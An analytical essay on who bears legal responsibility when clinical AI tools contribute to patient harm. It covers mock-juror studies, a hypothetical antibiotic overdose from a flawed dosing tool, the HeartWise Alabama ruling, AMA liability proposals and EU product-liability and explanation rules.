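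Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. The average ratings were:

| Doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
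|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Rejects nonstandard advice | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Accepts nonstandard advice | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejects standard advice | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

The dose and the harm are the same within the first two rows and within the last two. In both pairs, US participants gave lower ratings to the doctor who had disagreed with the AI, by about 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 in 2023. German physicians rated the two doctors clearly differently only when the dose was nonstandard.

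A doctor deciding what to do would instead compare accepting the AI's recommendation with rejecting it. If the AI recommends standard care, accepting looks safer. Tacconelli and colleagues found the two choices statistically equivalent when the AI recommends something unusual, and they conclude that the law leaves the doctor free to use her judgment. They also see the repeat study as evidence that people's views are stable. The pattern held, but the effect of disagreeing with the AI was only about a third as large as in 2020. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

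### The bind and defensive medicine

A doctor who follows the AI's advice can still be blamed if the patient is harmed. One psychiatrist in the interviews expected that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. A doctor can therefore face blame for following bad advice and extra blame for rejecting good advice, and she doesn't know when she decides whether the advice is good.

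A 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum* by Christopher Myers and two colleagues describes this as a nearly superhuman burden. According to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), they argue that responsibility shifts unduly to the person who appears to control the technology. They cite evidence, summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than health organisations, AI vendors or regulators. The article is a commentary, not a new experiment. Myers and his colleagues want health organisations to give doctors checklists for evaluating AI output and to track where the tools succeed and fail.

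Findings on responsibility are less uniform. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible, while physicians more often point to developers and institutions. It also cites experiments in which institutions received more blame after an AI-related injury.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault, and 36% assigned some to the AI itself. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share moved to the victim or to the person using the AI. None of the four scenarios was set in a clinic, where jurors might treat a professional user more strictly.

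A doctor who expects to be blamed for disagreeing with an AI may order a test to protect herself, which is known as defensive medicine. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about the extra scans, cost and anxiety. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist has read as normal, and two of those patients have something wrong. If she orders another test for all 100, two patients benefit and 98 have a test they didn't need. That may be good medicine for a possible brain bleed, but it may do more harm than good for a small lung nodule, where the next step could be a biopsy. Fear of a lawsuit would push her towards testing in both cases.

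Defensive medicine also makes oversight harder to measure. A radiologist who recognises a false alarm but follows it up anyway produces the same log as one who believed it. The hospital might send her for more training when she needs an assurance that it will support a well-reasoned override. If the software saved her initial judgement, the hospital could tell the two cases apart.

None of these experiments measured what doctors order, so the pressure towards defensive medicine is a reasonable prediction and not yet a finding. The American Medical Association is already asking lawmakers to protect physicians who use AI tools as intended. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports the association's concern that a tool may give plausible advice based on incomplete results that the physician can't verify. A saved list of the tool's inputs would at least show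 that results were missing, whoever has to pay for the harm.

### What simulated juries cannot show

The participants in these studies read a short scenario and answered alone, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides, receives instructions from a judge and discusses the case before it decides. Expert testimony could weaken the effect of an AI flag, for instance if a radiologist explained how often the tool marks harmless shadows. Testimony could also strengthen the effect, for instance if the patient's expert showed jurors the marked image.

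The differences between versions are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves, which do not forecast verdicts. Most malpractice claims also settle before reaching a jury. Tobia and colleagues reply that lawyers base settlements on what they think a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes still matter.

Every story also begins with an injured patient. When a doctor correctly overrides the AI, there is usually no injury and no lawsuit. The experiments leave out these cases, so they can't show whether disagreeing with the AI raises a doctor's overall legal risk. If her overrides are mostly right, they may prevent more claims than they cause her to lose. None of the studies varied the quality of the doctor's written reasons either. Researchers could do this by giving mock jurors the same case of a missed bleed with no note, a stock phrase, or a specific reason for the override.

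### The patient's claim to an explanation in Europe

A patient may want an explanation without suing anyone. Two European Union laws are relevant, but both are weaker in this setting than they first appear.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person, and it gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) points out that most clinical AI falls outside this rule because a clinician formally makes the decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation.

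The argument is strongest when the oversight is nominal. If a doctor signs a suggestion without reading it, the patient could lose the right to learn how the software reached it and also have no doctor who can give reasons. But a signature may not be enough to avoid the rule. European data-protection authorities have advised that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue the same about a risk score that doctors almost always follow, and the hospital's log of four-second approvals might support the claim. It is uncertain whether a court would extend the ruling from lenders to doctors.

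Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person who is significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage of patients but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, a category that covers most diagnostic and treatment tools. Ankolekar reads the Act more broadly, as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI recommendations in general.

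Patients have a firmer right to the record itself. The GDPR entitles them to a copy of the personal data a hospital holds about them, which should include a saved risk score and the doctor's note. This is another reason to write the note in words patients can understand.

Even a full legal right to an explanation would not guarantee a useful one. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and that too much technical detail can lead patients to defer to the doctor. A useful explanation would cover what the system recommended, its level of confidence and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives.

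Patients in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible for the decision. The doctor could tell the man with the abdominal infection that the software predicted a standard antibiotic would probably be enough, but that it had no information about his infection abroad. She could explain that she is therefore keeping him on the broader drug until the culture results are back, although he may not need it. She can then ask him to explain the plan in his own words to check whether he understands it.

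## Allocating responsibility when a patient is harmed

A good record shows what the doctor knew and did. If the patient is injured, someone also has to decide who should pay compensation, and the doctor is only one of the parties who might have to.

Suppose the man on cefepime is in a hospital that bought the poorly designed dosing tool, which falls back on his nine-day-old creatinine without showing its date or a warning. This morning's result is 2.0, but a fault in the link between the laboratory and the hospital's record system keeps it out of both his chart and the tool. The doctor approves "2 g every 8 hours", and for three days the man receives 6 g a day instead of 4 g. He becomes confused, has a seizure, falls and breaks his hip.

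The maker designed a screen that hid the age of the result, the hospital ran a faulty link, and the doctor signed the order. The man could bring a claim against any of them, but he would have to prove something different against each.

### Negligence by the doctor

In a negligence claim, the patient generally has to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused his injury by doing so. A doctor clearly owes her patient a duty, so the argument will be about the other two points.

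The doctor's lawyer can argue that the screen looked exactly as it would have with a current creatinine result. The patient's lawyer can reply that infections often damage the kidneys, so a careful doctor wants a current result before she sets the dosing interval. The doctor's position weakens with time. She did nothing wrong by giving the first dose, which is the same whatever the result. But by the third day, the chart of a seriously ill man still had no new creatinine result, and she could have telephoned the laboratory.

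The patient must also show that the extra cefepime caused the seizure. If experts think the infection would probably have caused it anyway, the claim fails even if the doctor was careless.

### The hospital's own duties

A hospital is normally liable, as an employer, for the negligence of its staff. This doesn't always help a harmed patient in the United States, where many hospital doctors are independent contractors. A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, for example in how it chooses, maintains and supervises its equipment.

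The man's lawyer would ask whether anyone had tested the tool with a missing creatinine result before buying it, and when the hospital learned that the laboratory link had failed. If a nurse reported the fault on the first day and nobody warned the wards, the case against the hospital is strong.

Recording a tool's errors makes patients safer, but it also creates evidence that the hospital knew about those errors. The hospital's lawyers might therefore prefer that it measured less. Yet if it never checked, the hospital would have to explain why it let doctors rely on a tool whose failures it had no way to notice.

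### Product liability of the maker

Under strict product liability, a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. In US law, a design can be defective if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, and a warning can be defective if it leaves out a serious risk. The man has good arguments on both points, since one line showing the date of the creatinine result would probably have prevented the overdose.

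US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, the patient would have to prove negligence. Many states apply the "learned intermediary" rule, under which the maker of a drug or device has to warn the doctor, not the patient. The rule does little to protect a maker that did not warn the doctor either.

Federal law can block the claim too. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding form of review, bars many state-law claims against a device's maker. Software excluded from the device rules has not gone through premarket approval. Its developer may argue that the exclusion applies because the doctor can review the basis for each suggestion, and may later argue in court that she should have done so. Both arguments are weak if the screen hid the date.

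| Claim against | What the man has to prove | His best evidence | The main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | She fell below the standard of care | Three days without a new creatinine | The screen gave no sign of a gap |
| Hospital | It chose, maintained or supervised the tool carelessly | An early report of the faulty link | The maker hid the tool's fallback on old results |
| Maker | The design or the warnings were defective | A dated result would have been easy to show | The doctor had the final decision |

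### The HeartWise ruling

The maker's defence in the last row came up in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, an Alabama case about heart-screening software. Justia reproduces the court's opinion, dated 26 May 2023.

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic, owned by two family doctors, licensed a screening programme from the company HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's headquarters in Texas. Employees entered them into software that compared each result with set protocols and marked it "normal" or "abnormal". No independent doctor reviewed the report before HeartWise returned it.

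Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound measurements as normal. One of the clinic's doctors said that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died, and that he didn't believe HeartWise received them. A nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson in September and, according to his mother, told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy attributed his death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

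His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for wrongful death, alleging negligence by HeartWise, the clinic and its doctors, and fraud by HeartWise and the clinic. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial. The Alabama Supreme Court changed part of that result:

| Allegation | Result on appeal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinic and its doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss it |
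| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | There was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on its website |
| Fraud by the clinic | Dismissed | He had decided to come before he saw the material in its waiting room |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissed | Several reasons, including the licence |

The revived claims went back to the trial court, so the ruling did not establish that anyone was at fault. The Supreme Court also did not decide whether HeartWise's advertising was false or caused the death, because the company had not raised those points in time. One justice would have dismissed the fraud claim as well. He pointed out that Sampson wrote on the clinic's form that he had heard about the programme from his sister, and left the "internet" box unmarked.

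### How much the contract counted

Bettelheim summarises the case in one sentence, saying that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This summary omits the revived fraud claim and presents one reason for dismissing the negligence claim as the only one.

The licence mattered because it showed which tasks HeartWise had taken on. The clinic kept final authority over patient care, so its doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to cardiologists. Alicia Sampson accused HeartWise of failing at these medical tasks, but conceded that Alabama's medical liability statute, which governs such failures, did not apply to the company.

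The court said that entering data incorrectly or using inaccurate protocols would have been HeartWise's own mistake. The plaintiff had alleged neither and had no evidence of either. Her lawyers argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but this was not in her complaint, and her experts had not said so. The cardiologist who testified for her said he was criticising the clinic and not HeartWise, because the programme suited people in their fifties and the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it.

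The ruling would therefore give the maker of the dosing tool only limited protection, even in Alabama. The man would claim that the maker's software used an old result as if it were current, which is much closer to a data or protocol error than to a failure to practise medicine. He would need to say so in his complaint and find an expert to support it.

Vendors also have reason to be careful with their advertising. HeartWise's brochure said the programme would eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but the company's defence was that the programme only screened patients and did not diagnose them. Even if a vendor's licence leaves decisions to doctors, the vendor can still face a claim over what it told the public.

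The software in this case applied fixed protocols, so the ruling is an uncertain guide to tools that learn from data. Newer litigation may matter more. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the United States are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* suggests that *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after he had used ChatGPT, may clarify developers' position. But no clinician reviewed ChatGPT's output before the user saw it, so the case won't settle how far a doctor's approval protects a developer.

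### The AMA's proposals of October and November 2026

The AMA wants legislators to decide more in advance about who is responsible. It released a framework on 29 October 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's reasoning that many aspects of development and deployment are outside physicians' control, so nobody should expect them to prevent the AI from harming patients.

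In November the association adopted a policy that asks for new laws. Bettelheim lists its main demands:

- Federal and state law should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.
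- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

In an indemnification clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court awards the injured man $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the maker, 40% to the hospital and 10% to the doctor. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the maker, the hospital pays $900,000 and the maker pays nothing. The man gets the same amount, but the maker, which could most easily have added the date, no longer has a financial reason to do so.

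The insurance requirement would protect the man directly. If the maker is bankrupt and uninsured, the man cannot collect the maker's half of the damages, $500,000, in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. Where liability is "joint and several", he can collect that half from the hospital or the doctor, who then pay for the maker's mistake.

*Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (KevinMD, 2026), an opinion article, argues that clinicians stop trusting a vendor whose terms put all the risk of its model's mistakes on their licences. It predicts that the successful companies will be those that make clear performance claims, define the intended use and offer clinicians real indemnification.

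#### Two weak points in the proposals

Protection for physicians who use a tool "as intended" may not help them much if the maker defines the intended use. Suppose the dosing tool's manual includes the sentence "The clinician must verify all inputs before accepting a dose." A doctor who didn't notice that the creatinine value was old has then arguably not used the tool as intended, so she loses her protection when she needs it. A law could prevent this by protecting her unless the maker had given her a practical way to do the check.

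The rule on required tools also needs a limit. *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, in Nashville Medical News, reports that under earlier AMA principles, whoever requires the use of an AI system must bear "all applicable liability". But if a hospital requires doctors to open the dosing tool and lets them override it freely, and a doctor ignores a red on-screen warning that says "creatinine 9 days old", it seems wrong for the hospital to bear all the liability. A hospital that requires doctors to follow the tool's dose has taken away much more of the decision and should bear more of the responsibility.

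### How hospitals, device makers and patients might see it

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, because flaws in an opaque system are hard for anyone else to identify. That is reasonable for flaws in the model, but less convincing for problems with the laboratory link, which the maker can't inspect, or for a shift that leaves doctors one minute per suggestion. The maker also can't notice that the tool does worse on one ward unless the hospital shares its results.

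AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed was commenting on regulation, not directly answering the AMA on compensation. But the two subjects are connected, because if makers monitor less after a sale, patients and doctors will have less evidence about who caused an injury.

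Bettelheim quotes no patients' organisation, but patients have an obvious objection to protecting doctors from liability. A harmed patient knows who his doctor is, and she probably has insurance. If the law protects her, he must instead sue a software company, pay experts to examine its system, and perhaps first persuade a court that software is a product. If federal law also blocks the claim against the maker, he may be able to sue only the hospital. Legislators could address this by protecting doctors only where the patient has a workable claim against someone else. The AMA's insurance and disclosure demands would help, but only if they take effect no later than the protection for doctors.

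### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has made it easier to bring claims against the maker. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. The 1985 directive left this unclear for software supplied on its own. The new directive excludes free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service from that date. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive.

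Liability is strict. The patient must prove that the product was defective, that the patient suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after it goes into service.

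A patient usually can't examine the software, so the directive changes how he can prove these things:

1. If he presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
2. The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
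3. If the product was defective and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If the case is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, he has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the man's hospital is in Germany and the maker released the tool in January 2027. His discharge letter, which shows a creatinine of 2.0 and a dose meant for healthy kidneys, should make the claim plausible. The court could then order the maker to produce the specification for handling missing results, its test reports, and complaints from other hospitals. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the documents show that engineers considered displaying the date but decided against it to keep the screen simple, he may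 be able to prove the defect without a presumption.

Proof that the maker broke a safety rule would also help him. He could not yet use the AI Act's requirements on transparency and human oversight, which won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so for now he would have to rely on the existing device rules.

Under two further provisions, the maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that someone else, such as a doctor, also made a mistake, and it can't exclude or limit its liability to the patient by contract. It may be able to recover part of the money from the other person afterwards. In a European case like Sampson's, a clause leaving final authority to the clinic would therefore not limit the company's liability for a defect. The family would still have to prove the defect, and experts who blamed the clinic for choosing the wrong test would still be a serious problem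 for them.

Under the directive, a maker can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might excuse a model that failed in a way nobody had foreseen, but it would not excuse a missing date. The directive also doesn't cover a hospital or doctor who merely uses a product, although a hospital that develops its own tool can count as the manufacturer. National law still governs negligence claims against users. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make some fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

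### The moral crumple zone and the liability sink

A concern about fairness underlies these legal disputes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how human operators can take the blame when automated systems they had little control over fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

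One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was closed. Similarly, the display that reads "2 g every 8 hours" misleads the doctor about the patient, even though it accurately reports what the software did.

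Lawton, Morgan and colleagues apply a related idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024), focusing more on legal liability than on blame. If a patient can sue the doctor for negligence much more easily than prove the software was defective, the doctor will tend to bear the cost of the software's errors.

Giorgetti and colleagues give an example of how a hospital could bring this about. The hospital introduces a decision-support system that outperforms doctors in research. It asks doctors only to check the system's output, then gives them more patients because checking is quicker than a full assessment. The doctors have so little time that most of them accept the system's advice. A doctor formally oversees the system, but her main function is to be someone others can hold accountable, and her liability may partly shield both the maker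 and the hospital that designed the workflow.

Giorgetti and colleagues also reject the comparison of decision support with ordinary equipment. HeartWise had told the Alabama court that its programme was like an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that an X-ray only records the patient's state, whereas decision support combines the patient's data with medical knowledge and produces a recommendation that a doctor could follow without further reasoning. By that test, HeartWise's software did more than an X-ray, because it labelled results as normal or abnormal, and its report recommended that Sampson follow up on matters such as his weight and smoking.

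The crumple-zone argument applies less well to most doctors who use these tools, because they can refuse a suggestion and so have more control than an operator who can't stop a machine. The argument is strongest when the screen hides a decisive fact, the hospital allows no time to look for it, or a manager expects doctors to agree with the tool. There is also limited evidence that the argument describes real verdicts. Mock jurors often blamed a doctor who had disagreed with an AI, but in the HeartWise ruling, the court sent claims against both the doctors and the company back for further proceedings.

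### The case for undivided clinical responsibility

Others think that dividing responsibility would leave patients less safe. A doctor with medicolegal experience, quoted by Sermo, says that her role as final decision-maker "cannot be ceded". One argument for this view is that the patient has one person who must answer to him and can't send him back and forth between the hospital and the vendor. Another is that, of the three parties, only the doctor can examine him, so she may catch mistakes that began elsewhere. She may also check less carefully if she expects others to pay for the tool's errors.

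The argument about incentives works only for errors the doctor can find. Full liability might make her telephone the laboratory on the second day, which would be good for the patient, but it can't make her see a date that isn't on the screen. It could also make her check everything. Spending 20 seconds looking up the date of a blood test for each of 40 suggestions would take more than 13 of the 45 minutes she has each shift for all her reviews. The maker, who would pay nothing, would have less reason to add the missing date to the screen.

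Some supporters of clinical responsibility accept part of this. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, a panellist says that physicians who use AI should understand that they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes. The same panellist wants mandatory transparency from developers, because physicians must know exactly what the tools can and can't do. This version of the view therefore depends on physicians having that information.

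The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of responsibility. A doctor can be responsible for explaining the injury to the patient, correcting his dose and reporting the fault, even if the system's maker should pay for most of the damage. Keeping those duties with one person protects the patient, but doesn't require the doctor to pay for all the damage.

### Testing responsibility against control

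A natural way to divide the cost is to make each party responsible for what it could inspect and change. The injured man's case contains four separate faults:

| Fault | Who could have noticed it in time | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The screen showed no date | The maker, and the hospital when it tested the tool | The maker |
| The tool used an old result without warning | The maker, and the hospital if it had tested a missing value | The maker, or the hospital by not using the tool |
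| The laboratory link failed | The hospital | The hospital |
| No new creatinine reached the chart for three days | The doctor, probably by the second day | The doctor, by calling the laboratory |

Under this approach, the maker and the hospital would bear most of the cost, and the doctor would bear a smaller share for the later doses. That seems fairer than making her pay all of it or none of it. It also fits the argument that the system should show the grounds for its recommendations, because she could not judge the dose without knowing how old the creatinine result was.

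But the rule is easy to abuse if it is taken literally. A maker could put the date behind three links and claim the doctor could have inspected it. A hospital could stop monitoring its tools and claim it couldn't have known about their errors. Responsibility should depend on whether a party could reasonably have found and prevented the problem, given the time and information it had or should have obtained. The earlier AMA principles are close to this standard because they would align liability with whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that this will often be the developer, the implementer or the buyer, and not the physician.

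Doctors can still be responsible. If the screen had displayed "creatinine 9 days old" and the doctor had time to read it, the main responsibility for continuing the dose would move to her. Her duties may also grow as the tools become common. KevinMD suggests that the standard of care for psychiatrists in 2026 increasingly includes how they oversee AI, and a court could expect the same of a hospital doctor. Better displays would therefore give doctors more control and more liability, which some may not welcome.

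Responsibility can't be assigned by control when nobody could have found the error. Suppose the laboratory link had worked and the date had been on the screen, but the tool had still recommended the wrong dose because of a rare combination of illnesses that no reasonable test would have included. No one would be at fault for the man's injury. The maker is best placed to pay, because it sells the tool to many hospitals and can spread the cost through its price or its insurance. Strict liability can make it pay, though under the EU directive the maker might avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The man would then bear the loss himself, unless his country has a separate fund for medical injuries.
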